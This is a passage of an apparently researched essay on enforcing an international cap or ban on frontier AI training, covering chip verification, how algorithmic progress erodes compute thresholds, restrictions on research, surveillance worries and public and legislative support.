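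Aguirre would build more of the checking into the chips, which could stop working without a regularly renewed permit or block connections to unapproved chips. Their replies to coded messages could also be timed to check roughly where they are. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the sender. Aguirre says current chips already have the hardware for a first version of these controls. But Scher and colleagues think owners could get around the security in today's chips, and that stronger mechanisms are two to five years away. Until then, they would rely on people inside the data centres.

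Company reports are the weakest form of verification, because a company can omit whatever would get it into trouble. Thezvi doubts that a law could make risk reports hard for a determined company to game. He adds that evaluators inside AI companies have not had employees' full access, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

Amodei's waiting period would be especially hard to verify abroad. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he compared an international speed limit to the SALT treaties, which limited US and Soviet nuclear missiles, and described such a limit as just at the edge of what is possible. But The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where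 it is answering questions about recipes. The same article adds that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance.

According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested measuring progress by perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Regulators could track it over time. But OpenAI applied it to base models, which have not yet had the training that makes them better at following instructions and solving problems, so the figure would not reflect those gains.

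Even perfect inspection would not stop a country from openly leaving an agreement. The MIRI draft provides for sanctions and export controls and, if those fail, action to disrupt the project. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips, a country that left might be able to train a dangerous model quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories could make that take a decade or more, but everyone would lose the useful work the chips do. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips, which makes countries more willing to sign their agreement but also makes it easier to break.

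### How better methods wear a cap away

Algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, lets developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. Suppose a capability needs 10^27 FLOP today, and the law caps training at 10^24. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years the capability needs 10^27 / g^t. It drops below the cap once g^t exceeds 1,000, which happens after

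t = 3 / log10(g) years.

Estimates of g vary widely. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which it was 2.5. Scher and colleagues use 3, from 2024 research on language models by Anson Ho and others. Ho and colleagues later compared models across many benchmarks and estimated it at about 6. In December 2025 Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft, looked at the least compute that any model had needed to match a given score between 2023 and 2025. His best estimate was about 60, but he warned that the analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes.

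| Yearly improvement (g) | Years until the cap no longer prevents the capability |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 3.9 |
| 60 | 1.7 |

The figure of 60 measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability others have already reached. Catching up is easier than getting there first, partly because developers can train on a stronger model's answers. Under a ban, they could still learn from today's strongest models, but nobody could build stronger ones, so the rate would probably fall. It would fall further if researchers could no longer test ideas in very large training runs. AI that does research could push it back up.

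An average rate also hides sudden jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Another jump like that would shorten the cap's useful life by nearly two years if g is 3. A completely different approach to AI might need so few chips that the cap would hardly matter.

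For these reasons, the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training. The restrictions apply to research on better ways to train general-purpose models and on more efficient AI chips, but not to research on particular applications. If they reduced g from 3 to 1.5, the cap in the example would last about 17 years instead of six. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap as methods improved. This would avoid restricting research, but the law would cover smaller and smaller computers.

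Research is much harder to control than chips, since a new method can be sent in an email. Scher and colleagues reply that few people can do the work. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and reward anyone who reports a violation. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and any of them could have a useful idea.

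Legal precedents for restricting technical knowledge are mixed. In the United States, information about nuclear weapons design can be legally secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech. The United States also treated encryption software as a weapon until 1996. By then programmers around the world were using strong encryption, which suggests that a method of training AI may also be hard to contain.

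### Surveillance and the people who would run it

Many people would object that a government able to enforce all this could also spy on its citizens. Aguirre answers that his limits would affect only a few large companies, and that regulators would see how much computing a chip did without seeing the data. Scher and colleagues note that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. They also argue that the greater danger to freedom is a superintelligence controlled by perhaps one to ten people.

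These replies are convincing for the first few years, but after that algorithmic progress becomes a problem for privacy too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if methods improve threefold a year, the size of the clusters that inspectors need to watch falls by two-thirds a year. A threshold of 16 chips would reach a single chip in less than three years. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to do so. Whether enforcement stays tolerable therefore depends on whether the research restrictions succeed, and those require monitoring people.

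Another worry is who would control the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei devotes pages to making AI behave and none to the officials who would hold the off-switch. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write the rules and use them to keep out smaller rivals. Amodei's proposals would spread the power somewhat, since he wants American states to remain free to pass stricter laws and courts to keep holding companies liable for harm. The MIRI draft would concentrate it much more, because the United States and China would each have a veto and every other country would have to accept the rules they agreed on.

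### Useful systems caught by a ban

An article in the magazine Persuasion argues against a treaty to ban superintelligence because AI that could help design a virus could also help design the vaccine. It adds that intelligence is subjective, like beauty, so nobody can measure when a machine has too much of it. This second argument is a good objection to a law that bans "superintelligent" machines, but a weaker one to a cap on compute, which people can measure.

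Good uses of an AI model are hard to separate from bad ones. After learning that one of Anthropic's models would find security flaws if a user asked it to fix some code, the White House imposed export controls that forced the company to suspend that model and another in June 2026. Thezvi argued in *AI #173* that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model much worse at programming, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both begin with finding it.

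Supporters of a cap reply that it would take away few of the tools people already have. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, and it allows for exceptions, even above the cap, for activities such as medicine and self-driving cars. Supporters could answer the vaccine example by saying that designing a vaccine depends largely on specialised models of proteins, which the draft encourages.

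A ban would block the next generation of general models, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how dangerous those models would be. AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI is a tool people can keep under control, much like electricity or the internet, and that if this is right, drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million could accept everything they say about chips and inspectors and still reject the agreement they propose.

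### How much support there is

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls on governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and control it, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people had signed it by the end of the year, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak, and political opponents such as Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement does not define a threshold or explain how to enforce one, which made it easier to sign. It also does not call for a ban on strong AI, unless building strong AI counts as developing superintelligence.

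Polls in the United States also show majority support for restricting superhuman AI. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults that autumn, and 64 per cent said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. In a YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute in September 2023, 63 per cent said regulation should actively aim to prevent superintelligence.

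Both organisations campaign for stricter rules, and the phrase "until it is proven safe" is easy to agree with because it sounds like the rule for medicines. Neither result shows how many people would accept slower medical progress or give up an assistant they use every day. By contrast, most respondents to AAAI's survey of AI researchers opposed halting AGI research on similar terms.

Legislators have restricted AI much less than the public says it wants. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to notify the European Commission, assess the dangers and report serious incidents. A California law in force since January 2026 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its strictest rules apply only to companies with more than $500 million in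 annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

Under all three laws, crossing the threshold brings extra duties, but a company that fulfils them may train as large a model as it can afford. Agreements between the United States and China up to December 2026 do not limit training either. Aguirre notes that the AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a cap that took as long to pass would fail only a few months after it came into force, unless legislators had set it lower to allow for the delay.
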